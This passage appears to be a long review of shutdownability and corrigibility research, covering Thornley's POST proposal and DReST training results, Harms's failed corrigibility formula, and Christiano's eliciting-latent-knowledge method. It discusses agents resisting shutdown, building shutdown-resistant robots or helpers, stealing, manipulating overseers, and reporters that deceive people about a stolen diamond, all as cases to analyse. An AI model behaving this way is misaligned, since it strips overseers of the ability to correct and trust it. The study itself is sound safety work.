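The dog shows that a sensible agent needn't meet the condition, but it is weaker evidence about what AI systems will learn. The dog's owner could see what was in its mouth, and many dogs that drop things on request have also learned to eat them when no one is looking. Thornley worries that an agent might learn both habits. Thorstad replies that designers would need to train in this particular dislike only if the agent were otherwise disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. Thornley argued that agents won't always do what people want, and Thorstad points out that this is a much weaker claim. A dog, for example, can sometimes disobey its owner without being disposed to kill them.

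### Preferences with gaps

Thornley chose to drop completeness. A person with *incomplete preferences* can have no preference between two options and still have none after a small improvement to one of them. For example, someone torn between teaching in a city and farming in the country may stay torn when the school offers another £50 a year. By contrast, someone exactly indifferent between tea and coffee will take the tea if it comes with a biscuit.

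Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, applies this to how long an agent runs. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions up to shutdown, and its length is the number of steps it contains. The proposal is to train agents to have *Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories*, or POST:

- The agent has a preference between many pairs of trajectories of the same length.
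- It has no preference between any two trajectories of different lengths.

The fact-finding agent would still choose four facts over three if both runs were short. But it would have no preference between any short run and any long one, even if one found no facts and the other found five. By Thornley's definition, an agent prefers an option if it reliably chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

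### Why the agent would not pay for more time

Thornley argues that an agent that chooses at random between long and short runs need not resist shutdown half the time, because outside the laboratory no action settles how long a run will be. An agent that gave some length a probability of zero could never revise that estimate, whatever it saw, and would bet everything it had against that length. A competent agent therefore treats resisting and allowing shutdown as two ways of spreading probability over the same lengths.

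Suppose an agent cares only about making paperclips. If it resists shutdown, it makes one fewer paperclip at the first step but is much more likely to reach a second step.

| Option | Paperclips if it runs for one step | Paperclips if it runs for two steps | Chance of two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

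An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists. An agent with POST compares the options one length at a time:

1. If the run lasts one step, allowing shutdown gives 1 paperclip and resisting gives 0.
2. If it lasts two steps, allowing gives 3 and resisting gives 2.
3. The only advantage of resisting is that it makes a two-step run more likely, and the agent has no preference between two-step runs and one-step runs.
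4. So by resisting, the agent would pay a paperclip for nothing it prefers, and it allows shutdown.

The last step needs assumptions beyond POST. Thornley first extends POST from certain outcomes to gambles, using three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. He then adds a principle called *If Lack of Preference, Against Costly Shifts*, under which an agent with no preference between several outcomes would rather not give anything up to make some of them more likely than others.

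Thornley's example is an ice cream shop that gives away ice cream and spins a wheel to choose the flavour. You have no preference between the flavours on the wheel, and the server offers to bias the spin for a dollar. You refuse, and you would refuse even if your preferences were incomplete. It would be odd to let the wheel decide when you could pick a flavour yourself, but pay to bias the spin when you couldn't.

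This verdict is hard to dispute for ice cream. Thornley also argues that training will teach agents the principle, because an agent that bribes a barista to hand over a particular one of two identical coffees wastes its user's money. That argument is less convincing for run lengths. The user doesn't care which cup arrives but may care a great deal whether the agent keeps working. If so, ordinary training could reward the agent for spending resources to keep running.

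Thornley uses these premises to prove *Neutrality*, which means that the agent never gives up anything it values to shift probability between different run lengths. A neutral agent therefore never resists shutdown if resisting always means giving up something it values. Thornley thinks it nearly always does, because time and energy used to resist can't also go into making paperclips.

### Taxes, windscreens and theft

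Thorstad compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that you shouldn't pay taxes because you will either go to jail or not, and in both cases you would be better off with the money. This argument fails because paying makes jail much less likely.

Thornley had already answered a case of the same form, from the philosopher James Joyce. A shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether you come back to a smashed windscreen or an intact one, you would rather still have the $10, but you should obviously pay. According to Thornley, you should pay because you prefer paying and having an intact windscreen to not paying and having a smashed one. The neutral agent has no such preference for a long run over a short one, so it isn't making the same mistake as someone who refuses to pay.

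That is a good defence of the agent's consistency, but people might still wish it preferred the longer run. Thornley gives an example that is at least as awkward as the taxes. An agent that looks after its user's bank balance can earn $1 honestly or steal $2. Either way, it will add another $100 if it keeps running. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% if it works honestly and 99% if it steals, so the expected value is $100 for honest work and $3 for theft. But theft yields a dollar more whether the shutdown comes early or late, so the neutral agent steals.

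Thornley replies that any agent that isn't fully aligned will sometimes do things people dislike, and that this one at least lets people shut it down afterwards. Thornley adds that they can then retrain it to dislike stealing, for instance by lowering the value of the theft from 2 to 0, after which it chooses honest work.

Changing that number is a patch that works only when the reckless choice has some other fault that designers can penalise. It doesn't help when an action's only fault is that it will end a useful run early. But patches are less worrying here than in a system that might refuse correction. If the agent really does allow shutdown, its designers can fix a mistake after it happens, instead of having to anticipate it as designers using earlier formulas did.

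Neutrality also leaves many ordinary choices open. Suppose one action earns $1 today, and another earns nothing today but $3 tomorrow if the agent is still running. Neutrality doesn't settle this choice, because the first action is better if the agent runs for one day and the second is better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore adds some further conditions to derive a stronger rule, *Neutrality+*. Under this rule, the agent works out an option's expected utility for each possible run length and adds these up, ignoring how likely each length is. The first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second.

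Designers can make some lengths count for more than others in this sum, but the agent's choices can't change those weights. The agent therefore behaves like a person who is certain that nothing they do affects when they will die. Thornley thinks these agents could be useful mainly because such a person might still save for retirement.

In Thornley's version of the investment case, the agent has a 99% chance of reaching the second day. If the chance were 1%, the investment would be worth 3 cents on average and the quick dollar would still be worth a dollar. But the investment would still score 3 and the dollar 2, so the agent would invest anyway. With these weights, a neutral agent can make long-term investments when it will almost certainly be shut down first, which is what Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for doing.

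### Training agents to toss a coin

Nobody had a method for making a trained system follow the formulas used as correction terms. POST has a training method, *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried it on simple agents in a single small grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended it to neural networks, including a language model, and tested them on situations they hadn't seen in training.

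In one of their grids, an agent can make two moves before it shuts down. A coin worth 2 is within reach. A coin worth 4 is too far away unless the agent first steps on a button that delays shutdown by one move. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row, and in the *i*-th run its reward for a coin worth *c* is

*λ*<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

Here *m* is the most the agent could collect in a run of the length it chose, so collecting the 4 in a long run earns the agent as much as collecting the 2 in a short one. The number of available lengths is *k*, and *a* is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length. The constant *λ* lies between 0 and 1, and Cullen and colleagues used 0.9 in the grids.

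Suppose the agent chose the long run in both of its first two attempts. If it takes the best coin in a third long run, its reward is 0.9<sup>2 − 1</sup> = 0.9. If it switches to a short run, the reward is 0.9<sup>0 − 1</sup>, or about 1.11. Repeating itself therefore lowers its reward, but it can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't simply alternate. The best it can do is choose at random. Thornley and colleagues proved that the policy with the highest expected reward gets full marks on two measures:

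- *Neutrality*, as a score, measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices over the available lengths. With two lengths it runs from 0, if the agent always makes the same choice, to 1, if it chooses each half the time. The formula is −Σ *p* log<sub>2</sub> *p*, where *p* is the probability of each length.
- *Usefulness* is the average share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available in a run of the length it chose.

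Cullen and colleagues trained agents with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. They also fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. They tested it on 1,000 descriptions with larger coin values than those in training. The default agents received the plain value of each coin as their reward.

| Agent | Usefulness on new cases | Neutrality on new cases |
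|---|---|---|
| PPO, default reward | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, default reward | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Language model, default reward | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Language model, DReST | 1.000 | 0.966 |

The default language model pressed the button and took the larger coin in all 1,000 tests. The DReST model did this 436 times, and the other 564 times it left the button alone and took the smaller coin.

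The DReST agents were more useful than the default agents in the new grids, which nobody had expected. The default agents did better on the grids they had trained on, but their performance dropped more on new ones. With DReST, that drop was 49% smaller for PPO and 35% smaller for A2C. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing randomly kept the agents from overfitting to the training grids, as other kinds of randomness in training do.

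### The coins the agent leaves behind

Thorstad's third objection concerns what the Usefulness score leaves out. In the grid with coins worth 2 and 4, three simple policies score as follows:

| Policy | Average coin value | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always press the button and take the 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Never press it and take the 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Choose between these at random | 3 | 1 | 1 |

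All three get a perfect Usefulness score, though the first collects twice as much as the second. If the far coin is worth 100 instead of 4, the neutral agent averages 51 and the agent that always presses gets 100, but the Usefulness scores stay the same. With two possible lengths, the neutral agent can lose almost half of what it could have collected, and with ten it can lose almost nine tenths.

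Thorstad calls this a high *safety tax*, a loss of performance in return for safety, and thinks an exaggerated view of the danger has led researchers to accept it. Cullen and colleagues don't dispute the loss. They say the average value of the coins would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness. But an agent can score well on that measure only by reliably choosing the longer run, which violates POST.

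Thornley replies that agents won't behave like this outside the grid, where they can't decide exactly how long they run, as they can inside it. They will instead follow Neutrality+ and pursue their goals without choosing at random. Even so, part of the tax remains. Suppose a research agent's overseers would gladly let it run for another week if it filled in a short form. The form takes a minute to fill in, and a neutral agent won't spend that minute just to make a longer run more likely.

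### Old cases, new rule

The coin-flip case that the correction term failed is also a problem here. In Thornley's version, an agent has a few steps to earn money. If a coin lands heads, the agent will earn nothing more, and people will let it run to the end. If the coin lands tails, the agent could earn another $3, but people will probably shut it down first. Before the flip, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the coin lands tails.

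| Option | Heads, long run, $2 in total | Tails, short run, $2 in total | Tails, long run, $5 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Build the robot | 50% | 10% | 40% |

A short run is worth $2 whichever option the agent chooses. A long run is worth (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5)/0.6 = $2.50 on average if the agent does nothing, and (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5)/0.9 = $3.33 if it builds the robot. A neutral agent therefore builds the robot if doing so costs nothing. As before, this happens because the robot changes what can be inferred about the coin from a long run. Neutrality+ is in effect the fixed-weights rule with run lengths in place of "press" and "no press", so it necessarily fails in the same way.

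Thornley admits that the agent will sometimes manage the news but expects this to be rare. The agent has to commit itself before the coin lands, because afterwards it has no reason to pay for resistance. Committing also costs money, and under Neutrality+ the agent won't build the robot if it costs $1. But it will build any robot that costs less than about 42 cents, and the limit rises with the stakes. If tails is worth $3,000 instead of $3, the agent will pay up to about $417. Thornley also replies that the cheapest way to commit will probably be one that people notice, and that the agent will probably commit to switching *itself* off after all but the best news, which he calls fairly benign. This is safer than resistance, but an agent that shuts itself down whenever its prospects are mediocre isn't very useful, and the third desideratum forbids agents to cause their own shutdown.

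Christian Tarsney and Ryan Greenblatt raised a related case. If an agent resists and survives, it may take this as evidence that it is powerful and can expect to make many more paperclips. Suppose that in the paperclip example it expects 10 paperclips instead of 2 if it resists and runs for two steps. The scores become 4 for allowing shutdown and 10 for resisting, so it resists. Thornley answers that surviving with almost no effort would be even better evidence of power. The agent will therefore put very little effort into resisting, which in his example raises its chance of survival only from 10% to 10.01%.

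Subagents remain a problem too. Thornley accepts that a neutral agent might build helpers that resist shutdown. But he argues that the easiest way for it to build a helper is to copy itself, which produces another neutral agent, and that building a capable helper that isn't neutral would take a training process that is easy to notice. That is plausible for helpers as complex as the agent, but the heavy machinery in the case from Soares and colleagues runs on ordinary software. If software that can't be stopped is slightly quicker to write, it is slightly better for the agent however long the agent runs, so a neutral agent will write it unless it already cares what the machines do after it has stopped. Similarly, in another of Thornley's cases, the agent builds a factory on top of the only shutdown button because that is the best site. He recommends having several independent ways to shut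 the agent down.

The agent needs to treat those backups as shutdown too. Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the arrival of a particular signal, so that a robot waits for a gap in the traffic before crossing a road. Being hit by a car doesn't send the signal, so the robot isn't neutral about it and will give something up to avoid it. Likewise, if the signal fails and people try to cut the power, the robot will give something up to protect its cable. Taylor's agent, whose button rarely jammed, had a similar reason to care about what people would do after a jam.

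### Where the judgement went

Starting from the theorem limited how far Thornley could adjust the proposal to fit known cases. POST is a single short condition, and when it led to a bad result with the coin, he argued that the case would seldom matter instead of adding a term to remove the result. This is close to Williamson's recommendation to accept a looser fit for the sake of a simpler theory.

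The premises have also become easier to test separately. In an earlier post, also called *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley combined the missing preferences with a principle he called Timestep Dominance, which was close to Neutrality. The later paper derives Neutrality from the principle about costly shifts. That principle involves neither shutdown nor run lengths, so anyone can look for counterexamples to it in any setting, including an ice cream shop.

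But the argument still depends on verdicts about cases. Thornley relies on one about ice cream, and Thorstad's verdict about the dog counts against one of the theorem's conditions. The definition of Usefulness also assumes that an agent does nothing wrong by taking 2 when it could have run longer and taken 100. The language model's perfect scores partly reflect that definition. They show that the training method works, since the model might have failed to learn the task, but they can't show that people would be satisfied with what it learned.

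The gridworld scores also measure only whether agents acquire POST. They don't measure whether those agents then refuse to give up reward to influence shutdown, which bears directly on the ice cream principle. Cullen and colleagues gave their language models 100 prompts with a choice between influencing a human overseer, for a higher expected reward, and leaving the overseer alone, for a higher reward at each run length. The default model influenced the overseer 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%. A neutral agent would never have done so, and 47% is about the rate we would expect if the model had merely learned to choose between two options at random.

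The team later fine-tuned two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and gave them situations in which they could pay to influence when shutdown occurs. According to a June 2026 post, also called *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, DReST cut the average probability of paying by about half. Qwen's fell from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%. Before training, paying was the most likely choice on more than half of the prompts for both models. After training, it was the most likely choice on 1% of prompts for Qwen and none for Llama. Since the models had not trained on such choices, this is better evidence for Thornley's argument than the scores in the grids, although the theory predicts a probability of zero.

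## Corrigibility as a single goal: a formula that passed its author's checks and failed

Thornley concentrates on one behaviour, allowing shutdown. Max Harms, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has a much broader aim in *0. CAST* (2024), the opening essay of a series. He argues that obedience, caution, openness and willingness to shut down all come from one simple property, which he calls corrigibility, and that developers should make it an AI's only goal. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target". Harms expects that an agent with any other basic goal, even a good one, would have a reason to resist correction whenever correction interfered with that goal.

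He supported the idea with many stories and a formula. The formula gave sensible answers in the cases he tried, but in November 2025 he reported that an agent maximising it would ruin the world.

### Cora and Prince

Harms informally defines a corrigible agent as one that cautiously treats itself as a flawed tool and focuses on empowering its *principal*, the person it works for, to fix the agent's flaws and mistakes. About forty short stories show how one such agent, Cora, behaves towards her principal, Prince. In one, Cora notices a candle burning in an empty room. Prince can relight the candle if she blows it out by mistake, but nobody can restore burnt wax, so she blows it out and tells him. In another, Prince orders her into a coma while she is painting his car, and she asks whether to put the paint away first.

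Some of the stories are unpleasant. Prince orders Cora to kill a burglar. She warns him that he can't undo it and suggests disabling the man instead, but obeys when Prince insists. Harms contrasts her with Ink, an agent that isn't corrigible. When Prince tells Ink to throw away all the food in his pantry, she gives the usable cans to a food bank, and when he tells her to kick a puppy, she refuses.

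Many people would rather have Ink in these last two stories. A reader can agree that Cora is corrigible when she kills the burglar and still think she shouldn't do it. The verdicts about the vase and the off switch, by contrast, concerned what a system ought to do.

### One concept or a mixed list

Harms asked readers whether their predictions of Cora's responses would match other people's, and whether her behaviour seemed to come from something simple or from a "gerrymandered hodgepodge of desiderata". He expected people to agree about the easy cases. In a harder one, an intruder holds Prince at gunpoint, and Prince tells Cora to shut down so that the intruder can alter her. Harms didn't know what she should do, but he thought such cases counted against the concept of corrigibility no more than borderline lakes count against the concept of a lake.

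One reader replied that the stories explained why each behaviour was useful without showing that the behaviours all belonged to one concept. This matters for Harms's strategy because, if it is dangerous to give an AI any goal besides corrigibility, somebody has to know exactly where corrigibility ends. Harms and the reader went on to disagree about where it ends. Suppose an agent shuts down when told to and never manipulates anyone, but uses its spare time to make diamonds instead of looking for flaws in itself. The reader would call it corrigible, but Harms would call it only semi-corrigible.

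Some of the stories support the reader. When Cora returns a dictionary to its shelf, Harms admits that this may not help Prince correct her, and attributes it to her natural caution. When she considers secretly drugging Prince to stop him drinking, she recognises that he would be better able to correct her sober, but she rejects the plan because it could be manipulation. So empowerment doesn't explain everything she does. Harms can answer that caution is part of his definition, but a definition with more parts can fit more stories. He also wrote the stories to illustrate the definition, so we should expect them to agree with it.

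It is also unclear how widely people share the concept. Harms wrote in *How I'm Evaluating Corrigibility Grant Applications* (2026) that even the members of a research group he had chosen himself seemed confused about the basics, and that to a first approximation nobody, including him, understood corrigibility. This doesn't refute his claim about the stories, because people can agree about cases without being able to explain how they judge them, as they do with grammar. But it is risky to assume that readers who agree have the same concept in mind.

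In 2024 Harms thought it safer to train an AI on well-chosen examples than on an equation, because he trusted people to spot subtle misbehaviour in a concrete situation. But he agreed with a reader that examples might not be enough. He expected an AI trained on a collection like his to memorise particular responses first and then learn a mixture of separate aims, and wrote that "only if you're lucky will that hodgepodge coalesce into a single, core metric". He hoped that a long period of testing and retraining would make this happen. Another reader worried that if the people choosing examples of manipulation disagreed about what manipulation is, the AI would learn a sensible rule only by luck.

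### A formula for power

Harms's first attempt at a formula compared what happens when a person acts with what happens when they do nothing. He gave it up because of a case in which an AI reads someone's body language and, as soon as they do anything, rearranges the world to suit them. The person gets everything they want, but which action they take makes no difference.

The next formula deals with this case by imagining people who act on values they don't have. Let *f*(*w*, *v*) be the outcome when a person holds values *w* but acts as someone with values *v* would. In a simplified form that Harms later used, the person's power is

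E[*v*(*f*(*w*, *v*))] − E[*v*(*f*(*w*, *w*))]

Here *v*(...) is how good an outcome is according to *v*. Both *v* and *w* are drawn at random from a list of possible values. Harms fixed the list in advance because an agent could otherwise gain by making people's values more random. The main term, before the minus sign, is high if acting on *v* gets results that are good according to *v*, even when the person really holds *w*. The comparison term, after the minus sign, measures how good the results would be according to *v* if the person held and acted on some other random values. Harms included it so that a powerless person would score zero.

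He tried the formula on a queen called Alice, who values pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50. She orders her favourite food 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. Her values are fixed in this version, and the comparison term is 13.3, the average value of the three foods.

| Alice's servants | Average worth of her meal | Her power |
|---|---|---|
| Bring what she orders 70% of the time | 44.5 | 31.2 |
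| Always bring what she orders | 70 | 56.7 |
| Ignore her order and read her body language | 80 | 0 |

The scores fit intuition well. Better servants make Alice more powerful, while servants who always bring her pizza, whatever she orders, leave her with no power. A reader later asked whether an AI might make people order whatever is easiest to supply. Harms correctly answered that if everybody has to order pizza, the formula's two terms are equal and people's power is zero.

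Harms's full measure of corrigibility multiplies the power an agent adds, compared with doing nothing, by a number between 0 and 1. This number falls as the principal's values move away from what they would have been if the agent had done nothing. Without this number, an agent could score higher by brainwashing its principal. But Harms pointed out that it also discourages harmless influence, such as talking about the history of philosophy. A reader added that the agent couldn't protect its principal from manipulation by other people, and Harms agreed.

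Harms then applied the measure to the three-step shutdown problem. The agent doesn't switch itself off at the start, even if it knows its principal wants it off, because it then couldn't respond if the principal asked for something else. It leaves the principal's values alone, helps them express what they want, and shuts down when they press the button. Harms wrote that this was a better solution to the toy problem than he had seen elsewhere. He also warned that the formula was certainly wrong in some respects, and that his solution didn't yet cover an agent that does useful work before anyone presses the button.

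### An agent that obeys only by mistake

The flaw shows up in a case with two equally likely sets of values and three outcomes. Outcome A is worth 1 under the first set and 0 under the second, B is worth 0 under the first and 1 under the second, and C is worth −10 under both.

An obedient agent looks only at what the person does. It brings about A if the person acts on the first set of values and B if they act on the second. A destructive agent also checks whether the action matches the person's real values. It brings about C if the action matches and obeys if it doesn't.

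| | Obedient, main term | Obedient, comparison term | Destructive, main term | Destructive, comparison term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* and *w* are the same | 1 | 1 | −10 | −10 |
| *v* and *w* differ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −10 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | −4.5 | −10 |

The obedient agent scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The destructive agent scores −4.5 − (−10) = 5.5.

When *v* and *w* are the same, the disaster appears in both terms and cancels out. When they differ, it appears only in the comparison term, where the minus sign turns it into a gain. The formula therefore requires obedience only when people act on values they don't have. Real people usually act on their own values, so in practice the agent brings about C. A worse disaster would raise the agent's score further, to 500.5 if C were worth −1,000. Harms concluded that such an agent would make itself impossible to correct and then convert as much of the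 universe as it could into garbage.

Harms had overlooked this possibility in his argument about the shutdown problem. The agent could see both the principal's values and the principal's actions, but he reasoned that its response would depend only on the actions. He had shown that an obedient agent would score well, but a maximiser does whatever scores best, and he hadn't considered agents that compare people's actions with their values.

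Harms had added that comparison to the formula to handle the body-language case, a fairly mild counterexample, and in doing so made a catastrophic one possible. Without the imagined mismatch, the main term would be E[*v*(*f*(*v*, *v*))], and the destructive agent would score −10 − (−10) = 0, while the obedient agent would still score 0.5. But an agent that ignored people's actions and read their minds would also score 0.5, which is the result Harms had wanted to avoid.

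Harms's bibliography lists Arbital, which already contained a warning about minus signs like this one. The subtraction in the correction term only removed the agent's reason to avoid a disaster, whereas Harms's gives the agent a reason to cause one. When he disclosed the flaw, he repeated the warning and extended it to values that are only imagined.

### Seventeen months

Harms had published the formula in June 2024. He found the flaw himself while working through a toy problem that another forum user had asked him to try. None of the other researchers who had read his essays seemed to have noticed it, but few people had scrutinised the mathematics and, as far as he knew, none of his colleagues at the institute had checked it seriously. One reader who reviewed the series very favourably admitted paying little attention to the formula, because it was unclear to them why a formula would matter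 for current ways of building AI.

The formula survived for seventeen months mainly because hardly anyone was testing it. The counterexample needed only a little algebra, and nobody disputes the verdict on it. After Harms published the flaw, a reader suggested turning it into an exercise. The exercise would present the formula and the hopes for it, warn that it was dangerously broken, and hide the answer.

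### Two repairs

The simplest repair is to delete the comparison term. The obedient agent then scores 1 and the destructive one −4.5. But Harms saw a new problem when people's instructions are vague. Suppose an instruction leaves the two sets of values equally likely, so that A and B are each worth 0.5 on average. If gathering power for itself until the person's wishes become clearer is worth 0.6 under both sets, the agent will do that instead of choosing A or B.

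Harms also considered keeping the comparison term but drawing the values a person holds separately from the values they act on there too. The obedient agent still scores 0.5, and the destructive agent's score falls to 0.25. However, this version keeps the minus sign, and with it a problem that Harms had noticed in 2024 and left for later. An agent can also raise its score by making each outcome as bad as possible according to everyone except the person who asked for it. If it could obey with versions of A and B worth −10 instead of 0 by the other set of values, its score would rise from 0.5 to 5.5 under both the original formula and the repaired one.

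This repair also assumes that the agent's response doesn't depend on people's real values. Harms pointed out that an agent chosen on that assumption would have to act in a world where it could often tell what people want, and that nobody could predict what it would do there. He kept the formula only as a cautionary tale and wrote that the most important lesson was not to trust his mathematics. The overview now has a note that the attempt "failed catastrophically".

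He kept the broader strategy. He still thought that corrigibility was much simpler than human values and that a near miss would be less dangerous, because an almost corrigible AI might help its developers correct the rest. But he had become less confident about this, because an AI can behave almost corrigibly and still have a design that developers would need to replace entirely to make further progress.

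Harms also expected tests to stop revealing flaws long before an AI was fully corrigible. He compares this to fixing an engine that makes a grinding noise. A mechanic can change parts until the noise stops, but the fault may still be there. The mechanic can find out by using the engine, but finding out that way with a very powerful AI could be fatal, so developers would need a good theory of what else to check. The formula had been in much the same position, because Harms had dealt with the flaw he had noticed, the body-language case, but that didn't rule out others.

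### Training on the stories

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) set out a plan for experiments five months before Harms reported the flaw. Its appendix turns the stories into labelled examples for language models. It replaces "corrigible" with an unfamiliar word, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigible" with ethical reasoning and long-term planning. An agent that puts the dictionary back gets the label "True", and one that gives the canned food to a food bank gets "False". The plan also included rewarding models according to a formal measure of corrigibility. The paper cites Harms's 2024 work for this measure, which was presumably the formula that later failed.

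When Harms spoke to Rob Wiblin for the *80,000 Hours* podcast in October 2025, essentially no empirical work had followed. The next year he took charge of a fund to encourage such work. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised at least $200,000 in grants and prizes, and *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026) lists eight grants totaling $132,000.

Ian Kahn received the largest grant, $35,000, to build a benchmark and to train models with corrigibility as their only goal. The benchmark will combine multiple-choice questions, models' reports about themselves, and simulated tasks that a language model grades against handwritten criteria. Ben Saudek, an undergraduate, received $3,000 for a smaller training experiment on how far the learned concept generalises and which similar concepts distract from it.

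These projects could help settle whether the stories share a single concept. If a model trained on some of Cora's habits also picked up others it wasn't trained on, that would be better evidence than a reader's impression that the stories belong together. The experimenters would need to rule out earlier training on Harms's essays, which are freely available online. A survey could test the claim on people. One applicant proposed to study lay people's intuitions about corrigibility, and Harms gave the proposal an honourable mention but no money.

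Harms still values mathematics as a way to "pressure-test our intuitions". Xuanyi Wang and Shuo Li Liu received $20,000 to attempt a new formal definition, with proofs that a computer can check. Hudson's research group received the same amount, although Hudson builds corrigibility from separate parts. Harms had compared this to growing an animal's organs one by one and stitching them together. In a 2026 debate with Hudson, he still thought this approach was wrong but accepted that progress on individual desiderata was meaningful.

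## Eliciting latent knowledge: looking for any plausible way to fail

Few people had tried to break Harms's formula, but Paul Christiano, who runs the non-profit Alignment Research Center, routinely tries to break his own proposals. In *My research methodology* (2021), he describes alternating between thinking of a way to train an AI system safely and trying to tell a plausible story in which that method produces a system that strategically deceives people and resists correction. If he can tell such a story, he changes the method or looks for another. Once he has a precise method and can't think of such a story, he considers it time to build the system and see how it works.

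Christiano invents new cases for each proposal, whereas a designer who knows all fourteen of Filan's cases can adjust a formula until it passes them. Christiano also needs only one easy judgment, that it is bad for an AI to deceive people and resist correction.

Christiano's one other ground for rejecting a proposal is that it makes AI so much more expensive or less capable that developers may use an unsafe method instead. Deciding how much extra cost is too much takes judgement, and he notes that it matters a great deal whether a safe method costs 1.01 times as much as an unsafe one or 101 times as much.

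Stories of how a method could fail also need checking. In one of Christiano's stories, an AI learns to predict videos by simulating the world atom by atom. It reads each video off the simulated computer that stores it, so it never needs to work out how atoms relate to the people and objects in the video. Christiano then noticed that this is impossible, because the simulation would have to include the computer running it. He replaced the atoms with a simpler model that was still alien to people, found no contradiction, and went back to improving the method.

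### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies this approach to a single problem. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system learns to choose actions that lead to videos they like. Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. In one, the diamond disappears while a screen in front of the camera shows a picture of it, so the predicted video looks perfect.

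To predict that video, the predictor presumably had to work out that there would be a screen. Christiano and colleagues call information that a system uses but doesn't report *latent knowledge*. They want to train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

The obvious way to train a reporter is to use situations simple enough for people to know the answers, and hope that it stays honest in harder ones. But at least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in training:

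- A *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond and puts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator looks for the diamond among those points and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A *human simulator* looks only at the actions and the predicted video, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

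| Situation | Video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens (in training) | diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Clumsy theft (in training) | empty pedestal | "No" | "No" |
| Theft behind a screen (too subtle for people to label) | diamond | "No" | "Yes" |

The translator we want and the human simulator fit correct labels equally well, but any mistakes in the labels make the simulator fit better. If people mislabel 10 of 1,000 examples, a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and a perfect translator matches only 990. The simulator fits the errors too, like the quartic that passed through the faulty reading. Christiano and colleagues mostly set this difficulty aside by assuming perfect labels, but they still couldn't solve the easier problem.

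### Builder and breaker

"Eliciting latent knowledge" describes the research as a game. A *builder* proposes a way to train the reporter, and a *breaker* describes a possible world in which training produces a bad one. The builder can ask for more detail and argue that the world is inconsistent, or that training would produce the right reporter. If that fails, the builder needs a new proposal.

The breaker has to show that the system understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows the answer is wrong. Borderline cases don't count. The breaker doesn't have to define knowledge, because the case is clear enough when a system predicts the picture on the screen while reporting that the diamond is safe.

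In one proposal, the builder has a person operate the vault, try to fool other people and label the results. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 and so finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated the observer would then give a wrong answer in training, and the operator, who knows what really happened, would have labeled the example correctly.

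The breaker answers with a reporter that simulates a much more careful observer, who checks all hundred weaknesses. It detects everything a human operator could do, so it does as well as the translator in training. But it misses an attack based on a fact about transistors that no human knows.

The builder can try to close that gap by having AI assistants teach people what the predictor knows. The breaker points out that training a network to predict may take far less computing than discovering the same facts in a form people can understand. For example, a future network might predict how proteins fold long before anything could explain why they fold that way. If so, the proposal fails because it needs too much computing, even if the assistants are perfectly honest.

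Better data didn't seem to be enough, so the builder turned to penalties on the reporter. A penalty on complexity might favour the translator, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how a person reasons, while a translator needs only a dictionary.

In reply, the breaker makes the predictor bigger, because translation might get harder as AI improves, while simulating a person doesn't. Suppose that simulating a person has a complexity of 1,000 units, and that the dictionary's complexity is a tenth of the predictor's size. The penalty favours the translator until the predictor's size reaches 10,000, and the simulator after that.

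The builder imposes a cleverer penalty, on reporters that use results from late in the predictor's calculation. The predictor calculates the video last, so a human simulator needs those late results, whereas a translator needs only the earlier results about what happens to the diamond.

The breaker responds by describing a careful thief who first makes the camera show a safe diamond whatever happens, then steals the real one only if nobody can find out. Suppose the predictor computes the tampering at step 3 and whether the theft happens at step 7. By step 3 it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, although its fate is still open. A reporter can save time by answering "yes" once it has established that either the diamond will be safe or people will think so. If this shortcut ever saves time in training without causing a mistake, training may favour it.

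Some exchanges ended less decisively. A penalty on the reporter's computing time might work, because a translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed, while a simulator has to do its own reasoning. The breaker could reply only that people's reasoning about the training examples might be too easy for the penalty to matter. Christiano and colleagues thought this left much more hope than the earlier counterexamples, and that a cleverly chosen set of training examples might still favor the translator.

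### The contest

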